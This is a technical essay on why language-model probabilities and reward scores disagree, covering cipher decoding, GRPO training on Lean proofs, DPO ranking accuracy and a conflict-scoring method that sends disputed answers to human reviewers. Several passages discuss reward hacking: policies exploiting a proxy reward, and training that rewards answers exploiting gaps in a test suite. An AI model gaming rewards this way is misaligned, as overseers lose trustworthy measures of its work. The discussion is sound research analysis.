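Some tasks, unlike translation, have exactly one correct output. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, including several of this kind. In one, the model had to decode a message by shifting every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The researchers compared messages that decode to probable English text with messages that decode to improbable text. The same rule decodes both, so a program that applied it would do equally well on each.

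GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the answer was probable text and 13 per cent when it was improbable. It reversed 97 per cent of word lists correctly when the answer was probable and 53 per cent when it was improbable. The probability of the input had a smaller effect. GPT-4 encoded 21 per cent of probable sentences correctly and 11 per cent of improbable ones.

Some of the errors show a bias towards familiar text. When asked to count 29 letters, GPT-4 answered 30, which appears much more often in ordinary writing. GPT-4 also made errors on rare versions of a task. It correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a cipher with a shift of 13, which is common online, but with a shift of 12 it decoded the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

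One can think of the model as combining how well a candidate sentence fits the coded message with how probable it is as English. Suppose the message favours the correct sentence over a wrong one by 100 to 1, but the wrong one is more probable as English, by 1,000 to 1. The combined odds are then 10 to 1 in favour of the wrong sentence. An exact decoder would rule that sentence out, however probable it was as English.

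The follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tested o1, an early OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It decoded 92 per cent of the messages with the most probable answers and 47 per cent of those with the least probable. All four tasks in this part of the study showed the same pattern, and o1 also tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable.

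The effect of rare task versions was much weaker. On the original tests, o1 did about as well on rare versions as on common ones, but the tests may have been too easy to reveal a difference. When the researchers made alphabetical sorting harder by using only words that begin with "i", o1 did substantially better at sorting forwards than backwards. On acronyms, it scored 100 per cent with first letters and 99.9 per cent with second letters, but used far more tokens on the second-letter version.

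McCoy and colleagues suggest two sources for the remaining effect. The model may favour probable strings at every step of generating text, including in its hidden reasoning. It may also favour lines of reasoning that lead to plausible-looking answers. They propose handing such steps to a component that makes no probabilistic judgements, such as a Python interpreter.

The evidence on newer models is less direct. In *A Small-Scale System for Autoregressive Program Synthesis Enabling Controlled Experimentation* (2026), GPT-5 had to work out the results of short programs that compare two numbers. It used more tokens and was less accurate when the programs had an unexpected form, and raising the token limit did not solve the problem. Because this experiment varied the form of the question, it does not show whether improbable answers cause the same difficulty.

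*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) tested whether models could predict exactly what real programs print or store. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, got 74.8 per cent of its completed answers right with high reasoning and 25.2 per cent with reasoning off. With high reasoning, its accuracy fell from 93.0 per cent on short printed outputs to 63.5 per cent on the hardest task, predicting the program's internal state partway through. Length and difficulty may be enough to explain this fall, whether or not the correct answers were improbable text. But the gap between the two reasoning settings suggests that a model that initially gives a verified answer a low probability may still reach it after working through the problem.

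These experiments all start from a known correct answer and measure how often the model misses it. They show that a low probability is weak evidence against an answer that is bound to look strange, such as a decoded string of unrelated words. They don't measure how often an improbable answer with a high score is correct, which depends on the scorer.

### Why training neglects rare correct proofs

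If correct answers can be improbable, training with a reliable verifier should raise their probabilities. He, Fried and Welleck (2025) tested this in *Rewarding the Unlikely* by training a model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. The model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, already had moderate skill. It made 32 attempts at each of about 9,600 theorems, and each attempt earned a reward of 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 otherwise.

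The training algorithm was GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a standard choice for training with verifiers. It compares each attempt with the others on the same problem:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, and $G$ is the number of attempts. The algorithm makes an attempt more probable if $A_i$ is positive and less probable if it is negative. If 4 of 32 attempts succeed, $A_i$ is about +2.65 for each success and −0.38 for each failure. A rare successful proof gets the same value as a common one. The algorithm also stops raising the probability of a successful attempt once it has increased by a set factor, such as 1.2.

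In principle, then, GRPO treats all correct proofs alike. To see whether it did so in practice, He and colleagues ranked the successful attempts on the first 800 problems by their probability under the initial model, then checked which had become more probable by the end of training. They found what they call rank bias: GRPO had usually raised the probability of the most probable proofs, but almost never that of the least probable.

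This matters most to anyone who can afford many attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts, known as pass@N, is

$$\text{pass@}N = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

Suppose training multiplies $p$ by 1.2. When $p$ is one half, the success rate on a single attempt rises from 50 to 60 per cent, but at least one of 512 attempts was already almost certain to succeed. When $p$ is 1 in 512, the single-attempt rate barely changes, while pass@512 rises from about 63 to 70 per cent. The gains at large $N$ come from rare successes, which GRPO neglected. On 200 held-out theorems, GRPO raised the success rate for up to 16 attempts, but the model before GRPO training did better when both models were given many more attempts.

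The cause is not fully clear. He and colleagues attribute the bias to the way the optimiser makes its updates, since nothing in the objective favours probable proofs. They reproduced it in a toy problem with a small network and 128 possible actions, so it doesn't depend on Lean or on language. Taking two or three update steps on each batch of attempts, instead of the usual one, raised the probability of rare proofs more often, which is another clue to the cause. They think the early steps push the probable proofs up to the limit, leaving the later steps to raise the rare ones.

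Their main remedy changes the reward:

$$r_i = R_i \left(0.75 + 0.25\, \frac{k_i}{G}\right)$$

$R_i$ records whether Lean accepts attempt $i$, and $k_i$ is the attempt's rank among all $G$ attempts, ordered from most to least probable. A correct proof gets a reward of about 0.75 if it was the most probable attempt and 1 if it was the least probable. An incorrect proof still gets 0. When nearly all the attempts at an easy problem succeed, the average reward is above 0.75, so training makes the most probable correct proofs less probable.

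The table gives the number of training problems each version solved in one pass through the data. Every problem was new to the model when it made its 32 attempts.

| Training | Problems solved, out of 9,600 |
|---|---|
| None | 7,707 |
| Standard GRPO | 7,860 |
| GRPO with two steps per batch | 8,008 |
| GRPO with the rare-proof reward | 8,023 |
| GRPO with the rare-proof reward and two steps per batch | 8,065 |

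The last version solved 358 more problems than the base model, more than twice the gain from standard GRPO. The three modified versions also used a stronger KL penalty, but in a control run the penalty alone did not substantially improve on the base model. The gain came with a slightly lower success rate when the model had only one or two attempts.

In a larger run, the model trained with the full recipe solved 88.8 per cent of the held-out theorems within 128 attempts, compared with 83.1 per cent for the base model. On miniF2F, a standard benchmark whose problems are harder and less like the training set, the rate rose only from 49.2 to 50.6 per cent. Most of the benefit therefore appeared on theorems like those in training. The model wrote short proofs without a long chain of reasoning, and He and colleagues leave open whether the remedy would help models that reason at length.

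Lowering the probability of wrong answers can also help. *CoRPO* (2025) cites a finding by Zhu and colleagues that penalising only incorrect attempts improved pass@k for every k, whereas rewarding only correct ones reduced variety. Making a probable wrong answer less likely leaves more probability for other answers, including correct ones that training has not yet sampled.

### Keeping the correct answers in proportion

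A bonus for rare proofs raises the question of how probable each correct proof ought to be. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, answer it by taking the base model's distribution and removing every wrong answer:

$$p(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, v(x,y)$$

The verifier's verdict $v$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the base model produces three correct proofs, with probabilities of 0.8, 0.16 and 0.04 per cent, or 1 per cent in total. Keeping only the answers with $v = 1$ raises these probabilities to 80, 16 and 4 per cent, so the proofs keep the same relative probabilities they had in the base model. Of all the distributions that contain only correct answers, the filtered distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the base model.

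Ordinary training with a KL penalty has nearly the same target. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones earn 0, the optimal model multiplies the probability of each correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ relative to wrong ones, which is about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1. In the example, 99.6 per cent of the output would then be correct, and the three proofs would keep their original proportions to one another. Kruszewski and colleagues therefore attribute the loss of variety to how training approaches the target.

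Ordinary training minimises the reverse KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p)$, which averages over the policy's answers. A policy that gave only the most common of the three proofs would have a reverse KL of just 0.22 nats. Its forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi)$, which averages over the target's answers, would be infinite because the policy would never give the other two proofs. Minimising forward KL preserves variety, but a real model trained to cover all the target's answers also produces more wrong ones.

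Their method, α-DPG, can be set anywhere between the two. DPG stands for distributional policy gradient, and the method rewards each answer with

$$\hat R(x,y) = \min\!\left(\left(\frac{p(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right)^{1-\alpha} - 1,\; M\right)$$

The cap $M = 10$ prevents a few extreme ratios from dominating. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, a proof with a target probability of 4 per cent and an actual probability of 1 per cent gets a reward of $\sqrt{4} - 1 = 1$. A proof that already has its target probability gets 0, and a wrong answer gets −1. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the exponent approaches zero and every correct proof gets the same reward, as in ordinary training.

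Kruszewski and colleagues tested the method with the same base model and a similar set of Lean theorems. With $\alpha$ at 0.25, it solved more of the 200 test problems within 256 attempts than any other method they tried, and its success rate on single attempts was considerably higher than the base model's. It failed to solve only three problems in 256 attempts that the base model could solve. Standard GRPO was more accurate on the first attempt but could no longer solve many of the hard problems. With $\alpha$ at 0.999, their method generally did better than GRPO.

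They also tested the rare-proof reward from *Rewarding the Unlikely*. It raised the success rate with one attempt but barely changed it with 256, a less favourable result than the original study reported. The two studies differ in training length and other settings, so it is unclear why their results differ.

The verifier was right to prefer correct proofs, but a further check suggests that the base model's probabilities often came close to favoring them too. For one test problem, the researchers measured the base model's probabilities for 16 solutions from each trained model. All were already quite probable. A single problem proves little, but the result fits the earlier finding that training with verifiers mostly makes existing abilities more reliable.

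### When the scorer is less reliable

One objection is that these are easy cases for the scorer. A search backed by the result of the game favored move 37. People judged the translations, the ciphers had known answers, and Lean checked the proofs. None of these checks resembles a reward model rating open-ended replies, like the one that misdirected Laidlaw and colleagues' language model. Among the successes, BLEURT is most like a reward model, but it only chose among translations that the model had proposed.

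The objection narrows the view considerably, but the view still holds when the scorer's method of checking works equally well on familiar and unfamiliar answers. Even then, the check may cover only part of what matters. The Lean theorems, for example, were translated automatically from ordinary mathematical problems, so a valid proof of the formal statement may not solve the problem its author had in mind. Verifiers can also reject correct answers, so a low score on a probable answer doesn't always mean the model made an error.

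A verifier that is good enough for routine problems can be too unreliable for hard ones, because the less often a model succeeds, the more of the accepted answers are wrong. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and the verifier accepts every correct answer. If it also accepts one in every 1,000 wrong answers, about half of the accepted answers are wrong. If it accepts one in every 100,000, the share falls to about 1 per cent.

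The training methods would pass such mistakes on to the policy. In the first case, the filtered target used by α-DPG would give about half of its probability to wrong answers. The rare-proof reward could do more harm, because the base model may seldom give an answer that exploits a gap in a test suite, and the method would then give that answer extra reward.

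## The view that the two should differ and neither need be wrong

A base model's probability is a forecast of which text will follow, while a reward is a rating of how good the text is, so the two can differ on the same answer and both be accurate. This view departs from both earlier arguments, in which a gap between probability and reward is a sign of a mistake in either the scorer or the model.

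### What a reward should match

If $\pi^*$ is the policy the developers want, then by Rafailov and colleagues' rearranged formula the right reward for an answer is $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{base}})$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. When the base model already gives an answer the probability the developers want, the log term is zero and the right reward is just the constant, whether that probability is high or low.

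Suppose half of all people believe a misconception, and a base model accurately forecasts people's replies about it. Short replies are four times as common as long ones. A scorer gives 1 to any reply that denies the misconception and 0 to any reply that asserts it, and β is 0.5.

| Reply | Base probability | Reward | Ideal probability | Log-ratio of ideal to base, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short denial | 0.40 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
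| Long denial | 0.10 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Short assertion | 0.40 | 0 | 0.10 | −1.43 |
| Long assertion | 0.10 | 0 | 0.02 | −1.43 |

The reward matches the log-ratio exactly, apart from scale and a constant. Its correlation with the base log-probability is zero, because the reward depends only on whether a reply is true and the base model's forecast depends only on its length. The forecast is still accurate, and every reward is correct. The two mildly conflict over the long denial and the short assertion, where the less probable reply gets the higher reward.

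With β at 1, the ideal policy would give the short assertion 22 per cent of the time and the long denial 15 per cent. So even a perfectly trained policy can assign more probability to a worse answer than to a better one.

This argument shows that a gap alone is not evidence of error, but it doesn't show that the scorer is reliable. Random rewards would also be uncorrelated with the base log-probability.

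### Longer answers

If a model gives each token a probability of about 61 per cent, which is a log-probability of −0.5 nats, a 20-token reply has a log-probability of −10 nats and a 200-token reply has −100. A scorer that slightly prefers the longer reply then seems to disagree with the model, which gives the shorter reply a log-probability 90 nats higher.

This happens often, because people tend to choose longer answers. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding by Singhal and colleagues that the preferred answer in a comparison is usually the longer one.

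The usual remedy is to divide the log-probability by the number of tokens, which gives −0.5 for both replies. But this average favours replies padded with predictable text. Adding 20 tokens that repeat the question, at −0.1 nats each, would raise the short reply's average from −0.5 to −0.3 without improving the reply. Chen and colleagues also point out that it is unclear how to sample from length-normalised probabilities, so the average doesn't describe what the model will produce.

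Averaging a model's probabilities over tokens can make a large difference to its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 answer by picking the option with the highest probability. Averaging over tokens raised the largest model's accuracy from 57.6 to 77.2 per cent on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose a plausible continuation of a passage, but lowered it from 73.5 to 67.0 per cent on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions.

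### Many wordings for one meaning

A scorer can respond to what an answer means, but a language model has to divide its probability among all the ways of wording it. Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition. In one of their examples, the question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. Suppose a model gives "bathtub" 40 per cent, "a bath" 15 per cent, "whirlpool bath" 5 per cent and "puddle" 10 per cent. Picking the most probable option on the list gives "puddle", although the three bath answers together have six times its probability.

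The effect also appears between two correct answers. As the reason why a bar closed, GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, which makes the second about 55 times less probable. When Holtzman and colleagues put the reason first and measured the probability of the bar closing, the log-probability was about −12 for both versions. A reward model that judged the explanation should also score the two about equally. In a longer answer, ten such choices of wording could lower the log-probability by 40 nats without changing what the answer claims.

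Their correction compares the answer's probability after the question with its probability after a generic lead-in, such as the word "because":

$$\text{score}(y) = \log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})$$

A rare phrase is improbable in both places, so most of its rarity cancels. The correction has the same form as the log-ratio in the reward formula, in that both divide by the probability an answer had to begin with. With the largest GPT-3 model, the correction raised accuracy from 33.2 to 58.0 per cent on OpenBookQA, another set of science questions, and from 61.0 to 66.7 per cent on CommonsenseQA, the source of the bath example. It lowered accuracy on ARC Easy from 73.5 to 63.3 per cent.

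It is less clear how much of the gain comes from removing competition between wordings. Holtzman and colleagues argue that this is the main cause of the gain, because raw probability does better when they reverse cause and effect so that every option leads to the same final sentence. Their figures support this for only four of eight models. For the largest model, accuracy fell from 85.2 to 83.6 per cent. The reversed sentences may read less naturally, which could have hidden a gain.

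### Typical text

Even among answers of the same length and meaning, the most probable one need not be the best. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the single most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, with a log-probability of −51. A particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails has a log-probability of −67, which makes it about 11 million times less probable. But nobody would expect to see 100 heads, because vastly more sequences have about 60.

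Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, define a text's information content as its negative log-probability, so surprising text carries more information. The average information content of texts sampled from a model is the model's entropy, $H$. They hypothesize that people expect text to be close to this average, so text that seems human has an information content between $H - \varepsilon$ and $H + \varepsilon$ for some modest $\varepsilon$. Text well below this range is dull, and text well above it is hard to follow.

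They tested this with a version of GPT-2 that wrote stories and a BART model that summarised news articles. For each prompt, the models produced text by several methods, ranging from beam search to plain random sampling, and five people rated each result. The human-written originals and the best-rated machine texts had information content clustered around the model's entropy. The worst-rated texts tended to have much less, which means the model assigned them higher probability. The pattern remained when information content was divided by text length.

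The hypothesis explains why a low reward for a highly probable answer may be unsurprising, since the answer may be generic. It is much less useful for recognising a good answer. Plain random samples from the model have, by definition, an average information content equal to the model's entropy, however poor they are, and Meister and colleagues treat being human-like as necessary for quality but not sufficient. A text's total information content can also hide problems, because a grammatical error early in a sentence and a run of very common words later could cancel out. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) therefore considers each word separately.

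### Why the correlation changes sign

These effects concern single answers. Tan and colleagues worked out what happens to averages over many answers, and found the opposite relationship. Their proof starts by taking the logarithm of the formula for the best policy:

$$\log \pi^*(y) = \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y) + \frac{r(y)}{\beta} - \log Z$$

Draw $N$ answers from $\pi^*$ and average both sides. As $N$ grows, the average on the left approaches $-H(\pi^*)$, the negative of the policy's entropy. Rearranging gives

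$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y_i) + \frac{1}{\beta N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r(y_i) \approx \log Z - H(\pi^*)$$

The right side is a constant, so if one large collection has a higher average reward than another, its average base log-probability must be lower by a matching amount. The chance that a collection deviates from this constant by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $V/(N\varepsilon^2)$, where $V$ is the variance of $\log \pi^*$ across answers.

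Their rank correlation of +0.38 is based on 50,000 answers from a 7-billion-parameter model. The model answered each of 1,000 prompts twice under each of 25 sampling schemes (five sampling methods, each at five temperatures).

They got the correlation of −0.93 by resampling each scheme's 2,000 answers with replacement into 2,000 large collections, then comparing the averages across all 50,000 collections.

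A relationship that changes direction when one groups the data is known as Simpson's paradox. A made-up example with two temperatures and three answers at each shows how it can happen:

| Temperature | Base log-probabilities | Rewards | Average log-probability | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −60, −50, −40 | 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 | −50 | 2.0 |
| High | −70, −60, −50 | 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 | −60 | 2.5 |

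At each temperature, the more probable answers have higher rewards, and the correlation across all six answers is +0.66. But the high-temperature answers have a lower average log-probability and a higher average reward.

Averaging alone does not explain the correlation of −0.93, because the averages of collections drawn at random from a single scheme have the same correlation as single answers. The −0.93 must therefore come mainly from differences between the 25 schemes. Tan and colleagues report that higher temperatures produced collections with lower base log-probabilities and higher rewards. The 2,000 collections from each scheme are very similar because they reuse the same answers, so the 50,000 points are closer to 25 independent observations.

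The experiment also doesn't test the theorem directly, because the theorem describes answers drawn from the optimal policy, and changing the temperature means drawing from a different distribution. Tan and colleagues argue separately, under simplifying assumptions, that changing the sampling method should move a collection of answers along the trade-off. They also found a correlation of −0.97 for a model based on Mistral 7B that had learned directly from preferences. For that model, they computed the reward from the ratio of the trained model's probability to the base model's, so a low base probability raised the reward by construction.

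Anyone who measures disagreement therefore has to decide what to compare. A developer who plots averages across temperatures or over training may see reward rise as base log-probability falls. The formula predicts this for a policy that is learning from a good scorer. But Laidlaw and colleagues' reward-hacking policies also moved towards improbable behaviour with a high proxy reward, so the developer can't tell from the plot whether a policy is learning from a good scorer or hacking a proxy.

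Comparing single answers across prompts can also mislead, because only differences between rewards for the same prompt are meaningful. The correlation of +0.38 pools answers to 1,000 prompts, and the correlation among answers to the same prompt could be higher or lower. Liu and colleagues' conflict scores avoid this problem by comparing answers only within a prompt.

### Models that still rank the preferred answer lower

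Chen and colleagues tested whether preference-tuned models give higher probability to the answers people prefer. On pairs of answers from common preference datasets, most of the models had a ranking accuracy below 60 per cent, meaning they gave the preferred answer the higher probability in fewer than 60 per cent of pairs, where guessing would give 50. This suggests that training on preferences does not work by making good answers more probable than bad ones.

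The table shows ranking accuracy, in per cent, on pairs from the AlpacaFarm dataset that had several human votes each. "Before" means the version without preference training, which is the pre-trained model for Llama 2 and a model fine-tuned on demonstrations for the others.

| Model | Total probability, before | Total probability, after | Per token, before | Per token, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
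| Zephyr 7B | 41.5 | 42.1 | 54.5 | 54.3 |
| Tulu 2 7B | 41.9 | 42.1 | 53.2 | 53.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.1 | 40.2 | 53.0 | 53.4 |

Length explains why the totals are below 50 per cent, but preference training hardly changed the rankings on either measure.

Zephyr and Tulu learned their preferences through direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced. DPO dispenses with a separate reward model. It uses $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{base}})$ as the reward and trains the policy to predict people's choices with the Bradley-Terry formula. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

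$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)} + \beta c\right), \qquad c = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_w \mid x)}$$

Here $c$ is the number of nats by which the preferred answer's log-probability is below the rejected answer's in the base model. The loss falls whenever training narrows this gap, even if the preferred answer remains less likely. If $c$ is 20 and training reduces the gap to 8, DPO's reward is higher for the preferred answer by 12β, although the model still assigns the rejected answer a higher probability.

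The two answers draw level when the first term inside the brackets is zero, which happens at a loss of $-\log \sigma(\beta c)$. Chen and colleagues prove that the ranking is correct exactly when the loss is at or below this value. With β at 0.1, the required loss soon becomes very small:

| Initial deficit, in nats | Loss at which the answers draw level | Strength of the training signal there, relative to the start |
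|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 100% |
| 5 | 0.474 | 76% |
| 20 | 0.127 | 24% |
| 50 | 0.007 | 1% |

The last column follows from the slope of the loss, which flattens as the preferred answer gains on the other. Once the preferred answer has closed most of a 50-nat gap, the pair has almost no influence on training.

Chen and colleagues used DPO to train GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on conversations that Anthropic had collected. When Pythia's loss on held-out data was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10 per cent of the training pairs that the base model ranked wrongly. The pairs hardest to correct tended to have much longer answers.

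A perfectly trained model would also show some of this disagreement. If a share $\alpha$ of people prefer an answer, the ideal policy raises its log-probability relative to the other answer by $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$ nats. When 80 per cent prefer it and $\beta$ is 0.1, that is about 14 nats, so a long answer that starts 50 nats behind should finish 36 nats behind.

Chen and colleagues conclude that such cases account for little of the shortfall. They calculate that ideal training would give Zephyr a ranking accuracy of at least 90 per cent on the AlpacaFarm pairs, for values of β from 0.01 to 10. The 90 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with their formula. They treat a unanimous vote as odds of about 1,000 to 1, which at a β of 10 moves an answer by only 0.7 nats. That could raise accuracy from about 42 to 90 per cent only if most of the base model's errors were smaller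 than 0.7 nats. The true shortfall may therefore be smaller than they report, although the low accuracy of the trained models doesn't depend on this calculation.

Making the rankings agree may not be desirable anyway. Early in Pythia's training, ranking accuracy rose along with the win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to the base model's. As the model moved further from its starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. Chen and colleagues suspect that widening the gap between the probabilities of preferred and rejected answers eventually damages the writing ability the model gained in pre-training.

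All the models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, and none of those in the tables has more than 7 billion parameters, so the percentages may not hold for current systems. Later work on DPO deals with the same separation between its loss and the model's probabilities:

- *FocalPO* (2025) cites Chen and colleagues' result and shifts the emphasis of training towards pairs that the model already ranks correctly, where DPO emphasises the ones it gets wrong.
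- *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), on a Polish language model, notes that DPO considers only the relative preference. If the preferred answer loses 5 nats and the rejected one loses 15, the loss improves although both have become less probable. The Bielik developers used a variant, DPO-Positive, that penalises any fall in the preferred answer's probability.
- *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives less weight to preference labels that look wrong. Even when none of the labels had been deliberately corrupted, its method and a recent rival each produced better policies than DPO by win rate, at 52.8 and 53.8 per cent, while their accuracy on clean preferences fell slightly.

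The last result fits Chen and colleagues' finding that a model's agreement with recorded preferences and the quality of its output can move in different directions, though the two studies may measure agreement differently.

### Gaps that remain

Length and wording explain some disagreements almost completely. In one of Chen and colleagues' datasets, made up of synthetic pairs of answers, most models rank the preferred answer higher about 77 per cent of the time by total probability and about 94 per cent of the time per token. But on Anthropic's conversations, the same correction raises the figure only from about 46 to about 52 per cent, so the models and the people still disagree on nearly half the pairs. Part of this disagreement could come from errors, either inconsistent human choices or poor judgement by small models.

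Researchers can also put a limit on how much wording matters. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, add up the probability that a model gives to all the listed options in a multiple-choice question. Whatever is left over is the most that other wordings could hold. If "whirlpool bath" has 55 per cent and "puddle" has 35, the remaining 10 per cent could not put "puddle" ahead even if all of it belonged to other words for a puddle. In general, wording can't change the model's choice when

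$$1 - \sum_{\ell} P(\ell \mid x) < P(\hat y \mid x) - P(y_2 \mid x)$$

where the sum covers all the listed options, $\hat y$ is the most probable option and $y_2$ is the runner-up. When Wiegreffe and colleagues showed instruction-tuned models the options and two worked examples, wording could have affected at most 5 per cent of the answers on any of three datasets. Nearly all the mistakes outside that 5 per cent need another explanation. Concentrating probability on the options didn't always help, either. For two models trained only to predict text, OPT 30B and GPT-3 curie, showing the options led to a substantial drop in accuracy.

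Other tasks, such as decoding a coded message, have only one correct wording. GPT-4's failures on improbable messages in McCoy and colleagues' tests were therefore not correct answers phrased differently.

Changing a single fact produces similar cases for open-ended answers. Suppose two courteous replies to the question about the South African president differ only in that one names Ramaphosa and the other Mbeki, so their style is the same and their lengths differ by at most a token or two. If an up-to-date model gives the Ramaphosa reply a log-probability 10 nats higher and the scorer rates the two equally, the scorer is wrong. The probability is still a forecast and the reward is still a rating, but a rating of correctness should have separated the replies. If instead the scorer strongly prefers Ramaphosa and the model favours Mbeki, the model is wrong.

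## The view that conflicts mark cases neither model can settle

If the South African presidency changed hands last week, neither the model's probability nor the scorer's rating reliably shows who holds it. Liu and colleagues designed a method for such cases. They treat a strong conflict between the two as a sign that an answer needs outside judgement, and propose sending it to a person. Their work appeared in March 2026 in the AI alignment track of AAAI, a large artificial intelligence conference.

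They describe reward training as a way to combine what two models have learned, and they offer two explanations for a conflict. "Complementary knowledge" means that one model has learned something relevant that the other has not. "Shared ignorance" means that neither has. Since a conflict can also run in two directions, there are four types, which look like this in general terms:

| Conflict | Complementary knowledge | Shared ignorance |
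|---|---|---|
| Improbable answer, high reward | The reply is safe, and the scorer has learned to recognise this, but the policy rarely gives such replies | The reply is harmful in a way that neither model has seen, and the scorer overrates it |
| Probable answer, low reward | The policy readily gives a harmful reply, and the scorer has learned to mark down that kind of harm | Neither model has seen such a request, so both numbers reflect something else, such as style |

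Liu and colleagues argue that conflicts often come from shared ignorance, where neither the policy nor the scorer has learned the right judgement. Their reasoning has some force, because two models that had both learned it would tend to agree, so conflicts should be concentrated where at least one has not. Training can pass on what the scorer has learned when the two models' knowledge is complementary, but when both are ignorant it pushes the policy towards whatever the scorer happens to reward.

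### Measuring a conflict

Log-probabilities and rewards have different scales, so Liu and colleagues standardise both before comparing them. They sample $N$ answers to a prompt from the base model and calculate the mean and standard deviation of each quantity over those answers. Their Proxy-Policy Alignment Conflict Score, or PACS, is the distance between an answer's two standardised values:

$$\text{PACS}(x,y_i) = \left|\, \frac{r(x,y_i) - \mu_r}{\sigma_r} - \frac{\log \pi_{\text{base}}(y_i \mid x) - \mu_\pi}{\sigma_\pi} \,\right|$$

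For example, suppose the base model gives four answers to a prompt:

| Answer | Log-probability | Reward | Standardised log-probability | Standardised reward | PACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 1 | 1.07 | 0.00 | 1.07 |
| 2 | −110 | 0 | 0.53 | −0.53 | 1.07 |
| 3 | −120 | −1 | 0.00 | −1.07 | 1.07 |
| 4 | −150 | 4 | −1.60 | 1.60 | 3.21 |

Answer 4 is the least probable and has the highest reward, so its conflict score is three times as high as the others'.

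A companion measure covers the whole prompt. It takes every pair of answers and checks whether the base model and the scorer put them in the same order. If $C$ pairs are in the same order and $D$ are in opposite orders, then

$$\text{K-T}(x) = \frac{C - D}{\tfrac{1}{2}N(N-1)}$$

Liu and colleagues call this the Kendall-Tau distance, but it is Kendall's rank correlation. It equals 1 when the two orders match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other, so it falls as conflict increases, whereas a distance would rise. In the example, the two orders match on the three pairs among answers 1 to 3 and differ on the three pairs that include answer 4, so the correlation is 0.

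Length alone can create such a conflict. Suppose the first three answers have 100 tokens each and answer 4 has 150. Their log-probabilities per token are then −1.0, −1.1, −1.2 and −1.0, so answer 4 ties with answer 1 as the most probable. Using these per-token values lowers answer 4's PACS from 3.2 to 0.7 and raises the rank correlation from 0 to 0.83. The log-probabilities in Liu and colleagues' published examples run to hundreds of nats, so they are totals rather than per-token averages, and length presumably affects the scores.

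Standardising also removes the size of the differences between rewards. If the four rewards were 0.01, 0, −0.01 and 0.04, every PACS would be the same as before. But the largest gap between two rewards would be only 0.05, which under the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people would choose the higher-scored answer about 51 per cent of the time. A scorer that gives the answers almost equal rewards can therefore appear to conflict strongly with the model.

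### Choosing what to ask people

The full method is called Selective Human-in-the-loop Feedback via Conflict-Aware Sampling, or SHF-CAS. Each round has six steps:

1. Sample $N$ answers to every training prompt from the current policy.
2. Keep the prompts whose rank correlation is below a threshold $\tau$.
3. Of those, keep the prompts whose mean PACS is above a threshold $\delta$, together with all their answers.
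4. If there are more answers than people have time to review, take the ones from the prompts with the highest mean PACS.
5. Collect people's judgements and train the scorer further on them.
6. Train the policy on the whole prompt set with the improved scorer.

The next round starts from the new policy and the new scorer. The process stops when the labelling budget runs out or no prompt meets both thresholds.

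The four-answer example has a mean PACS of 1.604. It would narrowly pass the strictest threshold in the experiments, $\delta = 1.6$, if $\tau$ were above 0. With log-probabilities per token, its mean PACS would be 0.57 and nobody would review it.

A threshold on the mean is more demanding than it looks. Each set of standardised values has a mean square of 1, and the average product of the two is their linear correlation, so the mean square of PACS is $1 + 1 - 2\,\text{corr}$. An average of absolute values can't exceed the root mean square, so

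$$\text{mean PACS} \le \sqrt{2\,(1 - \text{corr})}$$

A mean above 1.6 requires a correlation below −0.28, so at that threshold the method selects prompts where rewards tend to rise as log-probabilities fall. A faulty scorer can cause this pattern, but so can one that mildly prefers longer answers. Some prompts may be selected only because their sampled answers varied a lot in length.

### The experiments

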